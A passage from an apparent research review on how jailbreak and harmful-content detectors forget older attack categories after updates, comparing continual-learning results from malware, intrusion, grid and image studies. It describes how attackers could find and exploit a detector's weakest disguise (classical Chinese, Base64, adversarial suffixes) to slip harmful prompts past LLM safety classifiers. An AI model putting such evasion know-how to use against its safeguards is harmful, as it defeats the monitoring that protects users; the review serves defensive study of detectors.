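| 0 | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| 1 (adds classical Chinese) | 96.7 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| 2 (adds territorial claims) | 96.1 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
| 3 (adds dangerous advice) | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
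| 4 (adds gambling) | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| 5 (adds role-play) | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| 6 (adds equations) | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

The table shows almost no forgetting. Classical Chinese, which had the most time to decline, stayed between 95.2 and 96.7 through five further rounds. After the sixth round, every earlier category was within 0.8 points of its best score. Some of the differences are tiny in absolute terms. The test set for dangerous advice has only 184 prompts, and each of its scores from round three on corresponds to one or two errors.

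A second test of classical Chinese looks less stable. To check that the gains were not limited to its own traffic, the team also reproduced 500 attacks with a published method called CC-BOS, which searches for effective jailbreaks in classical Chinese. This set contains only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100%, and recall follows directly from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1).

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
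|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on CC-BOS | 74.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Recall on CC-BOS (%) | 59.8 | 88.6 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |

Recall fell by 7.8 points between rounds three and five, so the detector missed 39 more of the 500 attacks. F1 fell by only 4.3 points. Over the same period, F1 on Sangfor's own classical-Chinese set rose by almost a point, so testing on that set alone would not have revealed the decline.

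It is doubtful whether this counts as forgetting caused by the new data. Recall had risen by ten points in round three, although that round added no classical Chinese either. Each version is trained afresh from the base model, and two training runs on similar data can differ by chance. The changes are too large to be sampling error on 500 prompts, but one published run per round is not enough to separate the effect of the new data from ordinary variation between runs. The extra misses matter to anyone trying to block CC-BOS attacks, whatever caused them.

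In round five, ordinary fine-tuning lowered F1 by 1.5 to 2.0 points in each of the four earlier categories, and the new role-play category reached only 93.5. The system then corrected the update with a second training stage, which used reinforcement learning on all the stored data. The detector gives several answers to each example and receives rewards for correct verdicts, with larger penalties for missed attacks than for false alarms.

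| F1 | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Dangerous advice | Gambling | Role-play | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round five | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 93.8 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 73.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 68.7 |

The second stage brought every trained category back to within half a point of its earlier score or above it. But F1 on equations, which the detector had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This was still higher than before the round, so the second stage removed most of an accidental gain. In round one, the same stage raised the score on dangerous advice, then also untrained, from 69.4 to 71.3. Two opposite results are too few to show that the correction makes a detector worse at attacks outside its training data, but a team that tests only trained categories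 would not notice if it did.

The four drops in score after fine-tuning were similar in size, which suggests that the training run was slightly worse overall. If the role-play data had interfered with one category, that category's score should have dropped much more than the others. It is unclear from the scores whether the detector missed more attacks or blocked more benign prompts.

Ming and colleagues also give recall and false positive rates for two categories, in a test of which new examples to keep. This helps to explain the drop that Piet and colleagues saw when they retrained on uncertain data. When Sangfor's detector trained on every new example, its recall was 96.9% on gambling and 97.6% on role-play. When it trained only on the new examples that the previous version had got wrong or was unsure about, recall fell to 89.9% and 89.4%. (The F1 listed for role-play in that condition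 is the same number as the recall, which looks like a misprint. The size of the test set implies about 93.6.)

In this experiment, leaving out the easy examples reduced recall even though the labels did not come from the detector's own verdicts. Adding back a quarter of the easy examples on the side the old version handled badly, and half on the other side, restored recall to 98.9% and 97.7%. The experiment measured only the category that was new in each round, so it did not test whether dropping easy examples of an old category does the same damage.

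### Why Sangfor's categories were not rare in training

The detector's developer ran this study and selected the six example categories from 15. More importantly, none of the six was rare in the training data. Each had at least 2,000 harmful and benign examples, and cumulative retraining kept them all at full weight in every later round. Based on the earlier sections, we would expect little forgetting under these conditions.

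Dangerous advice was rare in Sangfor's traffic, and the team found only enough real examples for a test set of 128 harmful prompts. But after the system generated thousands of synthetic ones, the detector kept catching this category for three more rounds. A detector can apparently keep catching a rare attack category after updates if its training data contains many examples of it.

This depends on being able to generate good examples. The system failed to learn one of the 15 threats, an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training models. The models that write Sangfor's synthetic data are weak in such languages, and after two failed attempts the system passed the attack to human staff. This attack is probably the closest thing in the study to a category that is rare in both training and traffic, but the table does not include it.

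The team repeated the six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. All three finished with an F1 between 95.6 and 97.2 on classical Chinese, so the good final result does not depend on one model. The paper reports results for only the first and last versions of each model, so it does not show any losses and recoveries in between.

Sangfor's detector had already trained on about 200,000 records before the first round, and the paper gives a less detailed check of whether it retained what it learned from them. The paper does not break these records down by attack and instead reports F1 on six public benchmarks. Five scores were higher after round six than before round one, and the sixth, on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, was 0.2 points lower. The OpenAI score had dropped from 77.8 to 73.8 in round four before recovering, which was a larger fall than any in the six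 tracked categories. The detector could have forgotten an old jailbreak with a few dozen examples among the 200,000 without changing any of these averages.

### Learning jailbreaks after toxic comments

Before researchers applied continual learning to jailbreak detection, Qian and colleagues studied it for hate speech in 2021, and Omrani and colleagues studied it for problematic content more broadly in 2023. This work is now mainly of historical interest because detectors have moved to larger language models and have to handle jailbreaks as well as abusive posts.

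In a newer paper, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) mainly study the cost of running detectors, but they trained one of their models in two separate phases. The model is a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, a type of language model that processes long texts efficiently. They first trained it on about 500,000 examples of hate speech, toxic comments and personal information, together with harmless text. They then trained it on about 510,000 examples of ordinary and obfuscated jailbreak data, with none of the earlier material mixed in.

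| F1 on | After phase one | After phase two | If everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.628 | 0.301 | 0.15 |
| Hate speech | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.67 |
| Personal information | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.032 | 0.960 | 0.71 |
| Obfuscated jailbreaks | 0.697 | 0.927 | 0.71 |

The last column is calculated from the share of positive examples in each test set. It shows that the first-phase score on obfuscated jailbreaks is less impressive than it looks, because the detector had never seen such text and may have flagged nearly all of it.

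The detector's score on toxic comments fell by more than half, the largest loss in any of the four studies. Majhi and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting. The score fell because of low precision. The detector still caught 89.2% of the toxic comments afterwards, but only 18.1% of the comments it flagged were toxic.

The paper does not give precision after the first phase, but F1 sets a limit. For a given F1, precision is lowest when recall is 100%, and it is then

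F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.628 / 1.372 = 0.458.

At least 46% of the comments that the detector flagged after phase one were toxic. Since about 8% of the test comments are toxic, its false positive rate was at most 10%. By the same arithmetic, its false positive rate after phase two was about 35%. Recall after phase one could have been anywhere from 46% to 100%, so the detector may have caught more toxic comments after phase two than after phase one.

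A detector that blocks a third of harmless comments is of little use, but this failure is different from failing to recognise an old attack, and a team that monitored only recall might have missed it. The jailbreak data was 55% harmful, which may have shifted the detector's decision boundary and made it too ready to flag text in general. In that case, a higher threshold might repair much of the damage, but it would not if the detector has lost the features that separate toxic from harmless comments. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would help to distinguish these two explanations, but the study does not report it.

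Most of the loss happened during the first of five passes through the jailbreak data. The score on toxic comments had fallen to 0.303 by the end of that pass and stayed between 0.285 and 0.303 afterward, so stopping after one pass instead of three would not have prevented the drop. The score on hate speech fell to 0.789 after the first pass, then rose slightly to 0.803, even though the training data contained no hate speech.

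Detection of personal information, the easiest of the three tasks, hardly changed. A much simpler classifier that counted just 100 words or word fragments scored 0.988 on it, while a similar one with 20,000 features scored only about 0.51 on toxic comments. This fits the idea that detectors are less likely to forget a category with obvious surface features during later training than one that differs subtly from harmless text. With only three tasks, this is at most weak evidence, and all three had far too many examples to count as rare.

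### Which studies tested for forgotten categories

These results support keeping the old data when retraining. Both detectors retrained on all the data stayed accurate, while training on new data alone clearly did damage in at least one case. But the studies used different models, attacks and test sets, and none of them ran both procedures from the same starting point and tested every category after every update. A fair comparison would also need a fixed false positive rate, because much of the damage was false alarms.

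No study in the table did everything needed to show whether a detector forgets rare attacks. A study would have to include categories with few training examples, measure each category again after later updates, and hold the false positive rate constant.

| Study | Update procedure | Old categories tested again after later updates? | Fixed false positive rate? | Few training examples per category? |
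|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Cumulative retraining, weekly | No, only overall recall on the next week's prompts | Yes, at 1%, 0.3% or 0.1% | Probably for some jailbreaks, but without separate results |
| *AdaptiveGuard* | Continued fine-tuning on jailbreaks only | No, each attack only after its own update | No | Yes, about 50 |
| Ming and colleagues | Cumulative retraining, six rounds | Yes, all six after every round | No, mostly F1 | No, at least 2,000 |
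| Majhi and colleagues | Two phases, no old data in the second | Yes, by dataset | No, mostly F1 | No, about 500,000 across three tasks |

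## What malware and intrusion detection show about attacks that return

Researchers who study malware and network intrusion can test for forgetting more directly than those who study jailbreaks, because malware and intrusion datasets often record when a sample appeared and which named attack family it belongs to. Researchers can therefore update a detector month by month and then test it on attacks from earlier months. In these experiments, none of which involved text classifiers, detectors updated only on new data usually got worse at recognising old attacks, but the loss ranged from a few percentage points to nearly everything.

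The malware researchers' main dataset, EMBER, describes a million Windows programs, mostly scanned in 2018. In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) counted 913 malware families in EMBER's January data. Only 551 of them appeared again in February, alongside 425 others. Some families were much more persistent, such as Emotet, which was among the ten most common in 11 of the 12 months.

### An attack that disappears and comes back

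The clearest test of a returning attack comes from optical networks, which send data as light through glass fibres. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) uses recordings of six attacks on a laboratory network: jamming inside a channel's frequency band, jamming outside it, and scrambling the light's polarisation, each at two strengths. The detector, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, labels each minute of measurements as normal or an attack.

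The detector received batches of 100 samples, with 15 attack samples for every 100 normal ones. The researchers tested it on each batch, then updated it on that batch alone. Each of the six attacks ran for 200 batches before the next replaced it. The sequence then repeated, so each attack returned after an absence of 1,000 batches. The results are averages over 100 random orders of the attacks.

The score was balanced accuracy,

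(recall + share of normal samples labelled normal) / 2.

A detector that labels everything normal scores 0.5, however rare the attacks are. One that raises no false alarms and catches 90% of attacks scores 0.95.

Balanced accuracy dropped when the attack changed and recovered as the detector trained on the new one. The drops became smaller with each new attack, but they still occurred when an attack the detector had already learned returned. A second detector, trained on the first attack and never updated, recognised that attack when it returned but could not adapt to the other five.

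The length of an attack's absence made little difference to how well the detector recognised it on its return. Knapińska and Furdek compared the repeated sequence with one that ran forwards and then backwards. In the reversed version, the attack that ended the first half continued without a break, and the others returned after 400 to 2,000 batches. Balanced accuracy on the returning attacks was almost the same in both versions. The shortest absence, during which the detector saw only one other attack, therefore seems to have reduced accuracy about as much as the longest. Most of this detector's forgetting probably happens within the first 400 batches of an absence, but the test did not include absences as short as ten or twenty batches.

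The stream contained 240,000 samples, but the laboratory had recorded only 1,440 for each attack and 1,440 of normal operation. The same recordings must have appeared many times, so the detector was probably failing on samples it had already trained on. A real attacker's second attempt would differ more from the first than these repeated recordings did.

The proposed remedy starts when accuracy on a batch falls below 90%. It replaces normal samples in the batch with stored samples of the same attack until half the batch is attacks, then updates the detector. This raised balanced accuracy by about 1% on average, and the detector recovered 13.5 batches sooner, which would save about 22 hours at one sample a minute. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a 37% shorter recovery, but Knapińska and Furdek measured it on networks that also had an extra layer.

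Replaying old attacks this way helps the detector relearn them faster but does not prevent forgetting, because replay starts only after the detector has missed some attacks. It also depends on someone labelling the missed attacks soon afterwards.

### Fine-tuning compared with full retraining

Malware reaches detectors in a less artificial sequence, with many families overlapping and some continuing for months. In *Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), Sophos AI researchers started with a detector trained on files up to March 2019, then fine-tuned it on one new month at a time until July. Each round improved accuracy on recent files and reduced it on older ones. A detector trained on the whole period at once did well on both.

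Sophos AI estimated, however, that fully retraining twenty models every week, at $2,000 each, would cost about two million dollars a year. Mixing old files into the new ones was the best compromise. When the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed and took half of it from the past, the detector forgot less but was less accurate on future files, presumably because the old files had displaced new ones. When they kept all the new files and doubled the training data by adding old ones, the results were about as good as full retraining. This took twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas full retraining could take ten times as long or more.

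A lower learning rate also seemed to reduce forgetting. But when the researchers finished a full retraining run at the lower rate, accuracy improved on all the months in its training data, so the gain may have come from better training in general. They reported accuracy by month, so their results do not show whether a small malware family did worse than the rest of its month.

Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, repeated the comparison on a year of EMBER data. Their detector only had to separate malware from benign programs. They varied how much of the stored data they added to each month's new data.

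| Old data replayed | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| 1% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 95.4% |
| All | 96.4% |

Replaying 1% of the old data recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost by replaying none, and 20% recovered nearly three fifths while halving the training time. The old data soon outgrew any single month's data, so even 1% of it was a noticeable addition. But replaying half left accuracy a full point lower than full retraining did, a larger gap than Sophos found. Sophos tested a different detector on its own files, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

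Rahman and colleagues also tested 11 published methods for preventing forgetting. None did much better than plain fine-tuning on this task, and two that use small stores of old examples did far worse, with mean accuracies of 75.9% and 77.5%. Another of the 11, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for old data. It scored 92.8%, slightly below plain fine-tuning in the same test. Sophos was also disappointed with this method. In Ariffin and colleagues' network-traffic test, it reached only 3.2% accuracy when only the first update contained benign traffic.

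The losses were much larger when the detector had to name the malware family. Training started with 50 Windows families and added five at a time until there were 100. Plain fine-tuning had a mean accuracy of 26.6%, compared with 87.7% for full retraining. When the detector only had to distinguish malware from benign programs, the gap was under three points. In the naming task, each update contained only new families, so it didn't train the detector to name old ones. In the simpler task, each month's data contained both malware and benign programs, and many old families were still circulating.

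Most harmful-content detectors output a single verdict, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide to their overall accuracy. Detectors that also label the harm category could lose the ability to do so much faster if their updates cover only new categories.

### Which families the averages include

*MADAR* selects old files to replay from each malware family separately, half of them typical of the family and half outliers. The detector's owner can divide the replay budget among families equally or in proportion to their size.

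The choice between proportional and equal shares matters for a small family. By the December update, EMBER's archive contains 350,000 malware files from the earlier months, from about 2,900 families in all. Suppose the budget is 100,000 files, half of them malware. Proportional shares keep one malware file in seven, so a family with ten files keeps one or two. Equal shares allow at least 17 files per family, so the same family keeps all ten. But a family with 35,000 files then keeps about 17 instead of 5,000.

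Equal shares did no better than proportional ones on average accuracy and sometimes did worse. The baselines were 93.1% with no replay and 96.4% with full retraining.

| Files replayed | Random choice | *MADAR*, proportional shares | *MADAR*, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| 200,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
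| 400,000 | 96.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

The lower average accuracy is weak evidence against equal shares for a detector owner who cares about rare attacks. Most of the test files come from large families, so the average mainly reflects how well the detector does on those. The published procedure also doesn't reassign the unused part of a small family's share, so equal shares leave some of the replay budget unused, which could explain part of the lower accuracy.

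Choosing files for diversity was barely better than choosing them at random here. The same was true for Android malware, where both methods reached 96.9% with 50,000 replayed files, compared with 97.3% for full retraining on about 680,000. *MADAR* had a much larger advantage over earlier published methods in identifying Windows malware families, where its average accuracy was 85.8% and the best earlier method's was 66.8%.

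But the naming test excluded Windows families with fewer than 400 files, then used the 100 largest that remained. Those 100 families account for 337,035 of the year's 400,000 malware files, so the other 2,800 or so average at most about 22 files each. These small families are the closest equivalent to rare attack categories, and they contribute only to the combined accuracy in the table above. The Android naming test had a similar cutoff of 200 files.

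Ariffin and colleagues included one very rare attack in their intrusion tests. Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software, has only 11 examples in their data (seven for training, two for validation and two for testing), while the next smallest class has 5,499. Heartbleed is added in the last of the four updates, so no later update could make the detector forget it.

Replay worked well for these larger classes. With 10% of each old class stored, the detector reached 99.9% accuracy in both scenarios, close to full training. But if another update had followed, a 10% store would have contained at most one of Heartbleed's seven training examples. Even macro F1, which weights all eight classes equally, is unreliable for a class this small. Missing one of Heartbleed's two test examples would lower the score by about four points, and two examples are too few to show whether the detector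 recognises the attack in general.

### Malware caught before an update and missed after it

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, counted negative flips on malware, the files that one version of a detector catches and the next one misses. They call this security regression. If the previous version was the best so far on the old data, then

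forgetting = share newly wrong − share newly right.

Two updates can therefore cause the same amount of forgetting but very different numbers of new errors. In the paper's example, both updates lower accuracy by ten percentage points, but one introduces errors on 10% of the samples, while the other introduces errors on 30% and corrects errors on 20%.

The researchers used 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware, and updated their detectors every three months. After each update, they tested them on held-out apps from all periods so far. The table gives the average share of malware that the previous version caught and the new one missed. The last column gives results for detectors trained with an added penalty for departing from the previous version's outputs.

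| Detector | Fine-tuned on new data | Trained on old and new data | Fine-tuned with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 6.13% | 2.38% | 1.71% |
| Small neural network | 3.17% | 1.16% | 1.05% |
| Convolutional network | 7.08% | 2.91% | 3.35% |

These percentages are shares of all the malware tested, including files that the previous version had missed. The small network caught about 84% of the malware with plain fine-tuning, so 3.17% of all malware is nearly 4% of what the previous version caught.

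Keeping all the old data cut new misses by more than half in each case but did not eliminate them. The type of detector mattered about as much as the update procedure, since the convolutional network had nearly as many new misses with all the data as the small network had without any old data. The old version's regression rate may therefore not apply after an update that changes the detector's architecture.

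The averages also hide variation between updates. *Understanding Regression in Continual Learning for Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues) reports a smaller experiment on the same collection, in which one round of fine-tuning made the detector miss 15.8% of the previous quarter's malware that it had caught before. That would be around 20 files, given about 125 malware files in a quarter's test set. The researchers trained this detector with only one pass through each quarter's data, so its updates may have been less stable than those in the larger study.

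The penalty used in the larger study is an application of Positive-Congruent Training, the work that introduced negative flips. It adds the following to the loss for each training example:

λ · (α + β·c) · ½‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

f_new(x) and f_old(x) are the two versions' raw outputs, and c is 1 if the old version was right and 0 otherwise. The constant α keeps the new version close to the old one on all inputs, β strengthens this effect where the old version was right, and λ sets the overall strength.

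For the small network, the penalty cut new misses to a third and lowered recall by only 0.3 points. The tradeoff was worse on a second, larger collection, where Ghiani and colleagues found that new misses fell from 2.92% to 1.75% but recall fell from 84.9% to 81.3%. Precision rose, so the detector was flagging fewer apps. A detector that catches less malware before an update also has fewer correct detections to lose in that update. An owner who chose the version with the fewest new misses could therefore miss more attacks overall.

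The rates combine all malware families, so they do not show whether a detector completely forgot any small family. Such a gap would be especially useful to an attacker. Antivirus products can still catch exact copies of known malware with signatures, which are stored patterns that identify particular files. But slightly modified copies can evade signatures, so catching them depends on the trained detector. Similarly, the owner of a text detector could keep a list of known jailbreak prompts, which would stop exact copies but not a new request that uses the same jailbreak technique.

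### What changes when the input is text

The finding most likely to apply to text detectors is that training on new data alone harms performance on old attacks, while adding old data reduces the harm. The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over. These malware detectors usually learn from scratch, using features such as an app's permissions or the functions a program calls. A text detector usually starts from a language model that already distinguishes many kinds of text. In the jailbreak experiments by Piet and colleagues, retraining only the last layer on top of such a model gave excellent recall, so an update may damage less of what the detector has learned.

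Text also makes it easier to replace lost examples. In the 2022 malware tests, methods that generate artificial versions of old samples for replay barely improved on plain fine-tuning. Rahman and colleagues suspect that one reason is the strict limits on a program's features, since many combinations do not correspond to any program that runs. A language model can write a plausible new jailbreak much more easily. Sangfor's system generated examples this way for most of its threats.

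EMBER also has far more categories, with about 2,900 malware families in one year. The simulated traffic in Piet and colleagues' dataset has 74 distinct jailbreaks, and Ming and colleagues started with 15 threats. With fewer categories, a detector's owner can more easily keep examples of each one and test them all after an update. But text detectors may face more categories than these counts suggest, because antivirus companies have spent years naming malware families and researchers have not divided jailbreaks nearly as finely. The same disguise can also be used for many subjects, and a detector might forget one combination of disguise and subject while still catching the others.

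Labels probably arrive faster for text than for malware. Rahman and colleagues note that antivirus vendors often need weeks to agree on whether a new variant is malicious. A human reviewer can usually judge a plainly worded prompt in minutes, although encoded text or an unfamiliar language takes longer. If labels take four weeks and the detector is updated weekly, it goes through about four updates before a new attack is correctly labelled. Waiting for the labels leaves the attack out of those updates, but training on the detector's own labels may teach it that the attack is benign.

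## Whether adversarial and natural categories are forgotten differently

Malware authors alter their programs to get past detectors, but many people who send harmful prompts to a chatbot don't try to hide anything. For example, a bank customer who wants to bet on baccarat will ask about it whether or not the detector is good at catching such questions. Harmful inputs have a natural distribution if their frequencies do not depend on what the detector misses, and an adversarial distribution if people choose them by looking for what gets through. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) similarly describes adversarial drift as a special kind of drift that depends on the deployed classifier, and reports finding the idea in only two earlier papers.

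Updates might erase adversarial and natural categories at different speeds. Even if they don't, forgetting an adversarial category might do more harm. The harm is easier to assess than the speed, because assessing it is mostly arithmetic.

### How much harm the same loss does

Let p_j be the share of harmful prompts that belong to category j, and R_j the detector's recall on that category. If the shares are fixed, the detector is expected to miss this fraction of all harmful prompts:

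Σ_j p_j · (1 − R_j).

An attacker who knows the detector's weakest category, and can put any request into that form, gets through at the rate

max_j (1 − R_j).

In the earlier example, an update cuts recall from 95% to 20% on a category that makes up 0.1% of harmful traffic. If recall on everything else stays at 95% and each category's share of traffic stays the same, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 5.075%, or 75 more misses per 100,000 harmful prompts. If every attacker switches to the forgotten category, its former rarity no longer limits the harm, and the overall miss rate rises to 80%, or 75,000 more misses, a thousand times as many.

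The maximum assumes that attackers can switch freely, which is more realistic for disguises than for subjects. An attacker can write almost any request in Base64 or classical Chinese, but someone who wants gambling help gains nothing from a detector that no longer recognises dangerous medical advice. The harm from forgetting a subject therefore depends mainly on how many people want help with it, although that number may grow once word spreads that the chatbot answers.

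It also assumes that every missed prompt is equally useful to the attacker. The guarded model may refuse some of these prompts, or answer others poorly because of their disguise. If v_j is the average value to the attacker of a prompt in category j that gets past the detector, a well-informed attacker would choose the category with the largest v_j · (1 − R_j), which need not be the one with the lowest recall.

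### Attackers who learn slowly

Few attackers know which disguise currently works best, and finding out takes effort. Suppose the detector misses 5% of the prompts in 49 of 50 disguises and 80% in the last. An attacker who tries each disguise once gets about three prompts through, mostly by luck, and can identify the weak disguise by trying those three disguises a few more times, using perhaps 60 prompts in total. This search becomes much harder if the detector's owner suspends accounts after a few flagged prompts, but only one person has to do it if others can copy the result.

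Let s be the share of attackers who have switched to the weakest category, while the rest carry on as before. The miss rate is then

(1 − s) · Σ_j p_j(1 − R_j) + s · max_j(1 − R_j).

In the 0.1% example, this gives 5.8% if one attacker in a hundred switches, 12.6% if one in ten does, and 42.5% if half do. A small share of informed attackers can do more damage than the fixed-frequency formula predicts for the whole population.

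The damage also depends on how long the gap stays open. If s starts at 0.1% and doubles every week, the miss rate is 5.2% after one week, 6.3% after four and 24% after eight. Ming and colleagues report that their system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, whereas Sangfor's manual process took between a few days and a couple of weeks. Either would be fast enough here if somebody noticed the gap early, but not if they noticed it after two months.

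The simulated users in Piet and colleagues' dataset copy others in this way. Half of them follow whichever jailbreak is gaining votes fastest on a sharing website. Votes are supposed to reflect whether a prompt works, so a forgotten disguise would presumably become more popular if the detector protected the chatbot the voters used. The detector didn't protect that chatbot, and the researchers explicitly assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

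### Arguments about the speed of forgetting

Many jailbreaks are templates whose copies differ only in the request inserted. A detector should learn such a narrow category quickly, and relearn it quickly if it returns. *AdaptiveGuard* learned most of its attacks quickly, although the slowest took 38 update steps. In Hacohen and Tuytelaars's experiments, image classifiers tended to retain what they had learned early, so detectors might also retain attacks that are easy to learn. But nobody has confirmed this for jailbreaks, and part of *AdaptiveGuard*'s speed may come from a growing tendency to flag any prompt.

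A detector may also learn a template easily because the template contains a conspicuous phrase, but what the detector learns would then be fragile. When Piet and colleagues cleaned their data, they noticed that "if you have understood" often appeared near the end of popular jailbreaks. A search for a few such phrases produced 318 candidates, 223 of which were jailbreaks that work for any request. The phrases were useful clues, but they also appeared in other text.

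The small detector from the earlier section shows why this could matter. It recognised an attack by one feature with a weight of 3, and stopped detecting it after training on 12 harmless examples with the same feature. If the attack instead had three features with a weight of 1 each, and the harmless examples had only one of them, it would take about 36 harmless examples for the detector to miss the attack, because those examples would start with lower scores and training would have less to correct. This is only an illustration, since real detectors may not rely on single phrases.

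Natural harmful content is usually more varied than adversarial content. People who want dangerous medical advice phrase their questions in many ways, and they share much of their vocabulary with people asking other questions, both harmful and harmless. Because of this overlap, retraining could help a detector remember a rare subject if the new examples that resemble it are mostly harmful, or contribute to forgetting if they are mostly harmless.

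Some evidence suggests that models initially learn rare categories less well. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), three safety-trained language models gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time in harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data and 16.5% of the time in the others. A staged training method reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, so the rate for rare categories was still about 1.7 times as high. These models write answers rather than detect harm, and the comparison doesn't measure how later updates affect rare categories.

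Training on attacks can also damage performance on ordinary content. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) warns that training only on adversarial examples can make a model forget its original data, and mixes original examples back in to prevent this. Majhi and colleagues' detector became much less precise on toxic comments after a round of training on jailbreak data. Neither result shows that natural content is more easily forgotten than attacks, because neither study trained on natural content alone and measured the loss in performance on attacks.

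Some attacks depend so closely on one detector that an update might stop them by accident. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) examined 22 machine-generated attacks that fooled a detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The detector gave the 18 attacks short enough for it to read in full an average score of about 0.01, which indicates a safe prompt. Llama Guard gave the same set of attacks an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary safe text, because the suffixes that hid the attacks from the DeBERTa detector made them easier for Llama Guard to detect.

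Two versions of the same detector would differ less than Llama Guard and DeBERTa do, but recall on stored suffix attacks could still rise after an update that contained no similar attacks. That rise would not show that the new version is protected against the technique, because an attacker could generate new suffixes for it.

### Detectors trained in turn against learning attackers

The most direct evidence about attackers who respond to detector updates comes from simulated electricity grids. In *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection*, Aslami, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker that disturbs a grid's frequency by changing the settings of the inverters that connect solar panels and similar sources to it. The detector must identify which of ten points in the grid is under attack, or report that none is.

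The original detector learned from a scripted attack, which targets the same point throughout. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that causes large disturbances without being located. They fine-tuned the detector on this attacker alone, trained the next attacker against the updated detector, and continued for four rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct detections.

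| Detector | Scripted attack | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| After round 1 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 18.1 |
| After round 2 | 19.0 | 38.6 | 68.6 | 2.4 | 13.3 |
| After round 3 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 72.3 | 2.4 |
| After round 4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 83.1 |
| Trained on all five | 75.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 |

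Detection of the scripted attack fell from 71.6% to 23.6% after one round. Aslami and colleagues report that detection of older attacks fell by an average factor of 1.7 after one round, 2.3 after two and 3.1 after three. Simple averages of the ratios in their table are higher, at about 2.2, 2.9 and 3.7, so they may have calculated the average differently. The individual figures are also imprecise. Nearly all the percentages for the learned attackers are multiples of 1/83, and a five-second simulation contains 83 detection decisions, so each figure probably comes from one simulation and has a sampling error of up to about five points.

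The experiment has no natural category to serve as a control, because every column of results is for an attack. The scripted attack comes closest, since nobody designed it to evade the detector. The detector forgot it fastest: after one more round, detection of it fell by a factor of 3.0, compared with 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7 for the first three learned attackers.

Similarity among the learned attackers could explain the whole difference in how fast the detector forgot the attacks. Each attacker started from the previous one's strategy, and Aslami and colleagues found that the attackers' behaviour changed little between rounds. Training against one therefore gave the detector some practice against the others, but none against the scripted attack, which was unlike them. So the result doesn't show that detectors forget natural categories faster.

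The category a detector misses most often is not always the most attractive to an attacker. After round four, the scripted attack was the hardest to detect, but it disturbs the grid only about an eightieth as much as the learned attacks do. Disturbance multiplied by miss rate is 2.4 for the scripted attack and 193 for attacker 1. An attacker choosing among the old methods would therefore reuse attacker 1's, even though the detector still catches it slightly more often.

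Each new attacker seems to have exploited weaknesses specific to the latest detector. Attacker 4 trained against the round-three detector, which caught 2.4% of its attacks. The original detector, which had never trained on any of the learned attackers, caught 22.8%. The DeBERTa attacks also did not fully transfer from one detector to another.

### Image classifiers that learn one attack after another

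*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that must keep working as new attacks appear. In continual robust training, the owner first trains the classifier on images altered by a known attack, then fine-tunes it each time someone discovers a new one. The attacks in the main experiment were ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the changes to an image; StAdv, which bends the image slightly; ℓ∞, which limits the change to each pixel value; and ReColor, which shifts the colours. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 images when each update used only the newest attack.

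| Accuracy (%) after training on | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Mean of the four attacks | Worst attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 36.3 | 1.2 |
| StAdv | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 37.0 | 5.9 |
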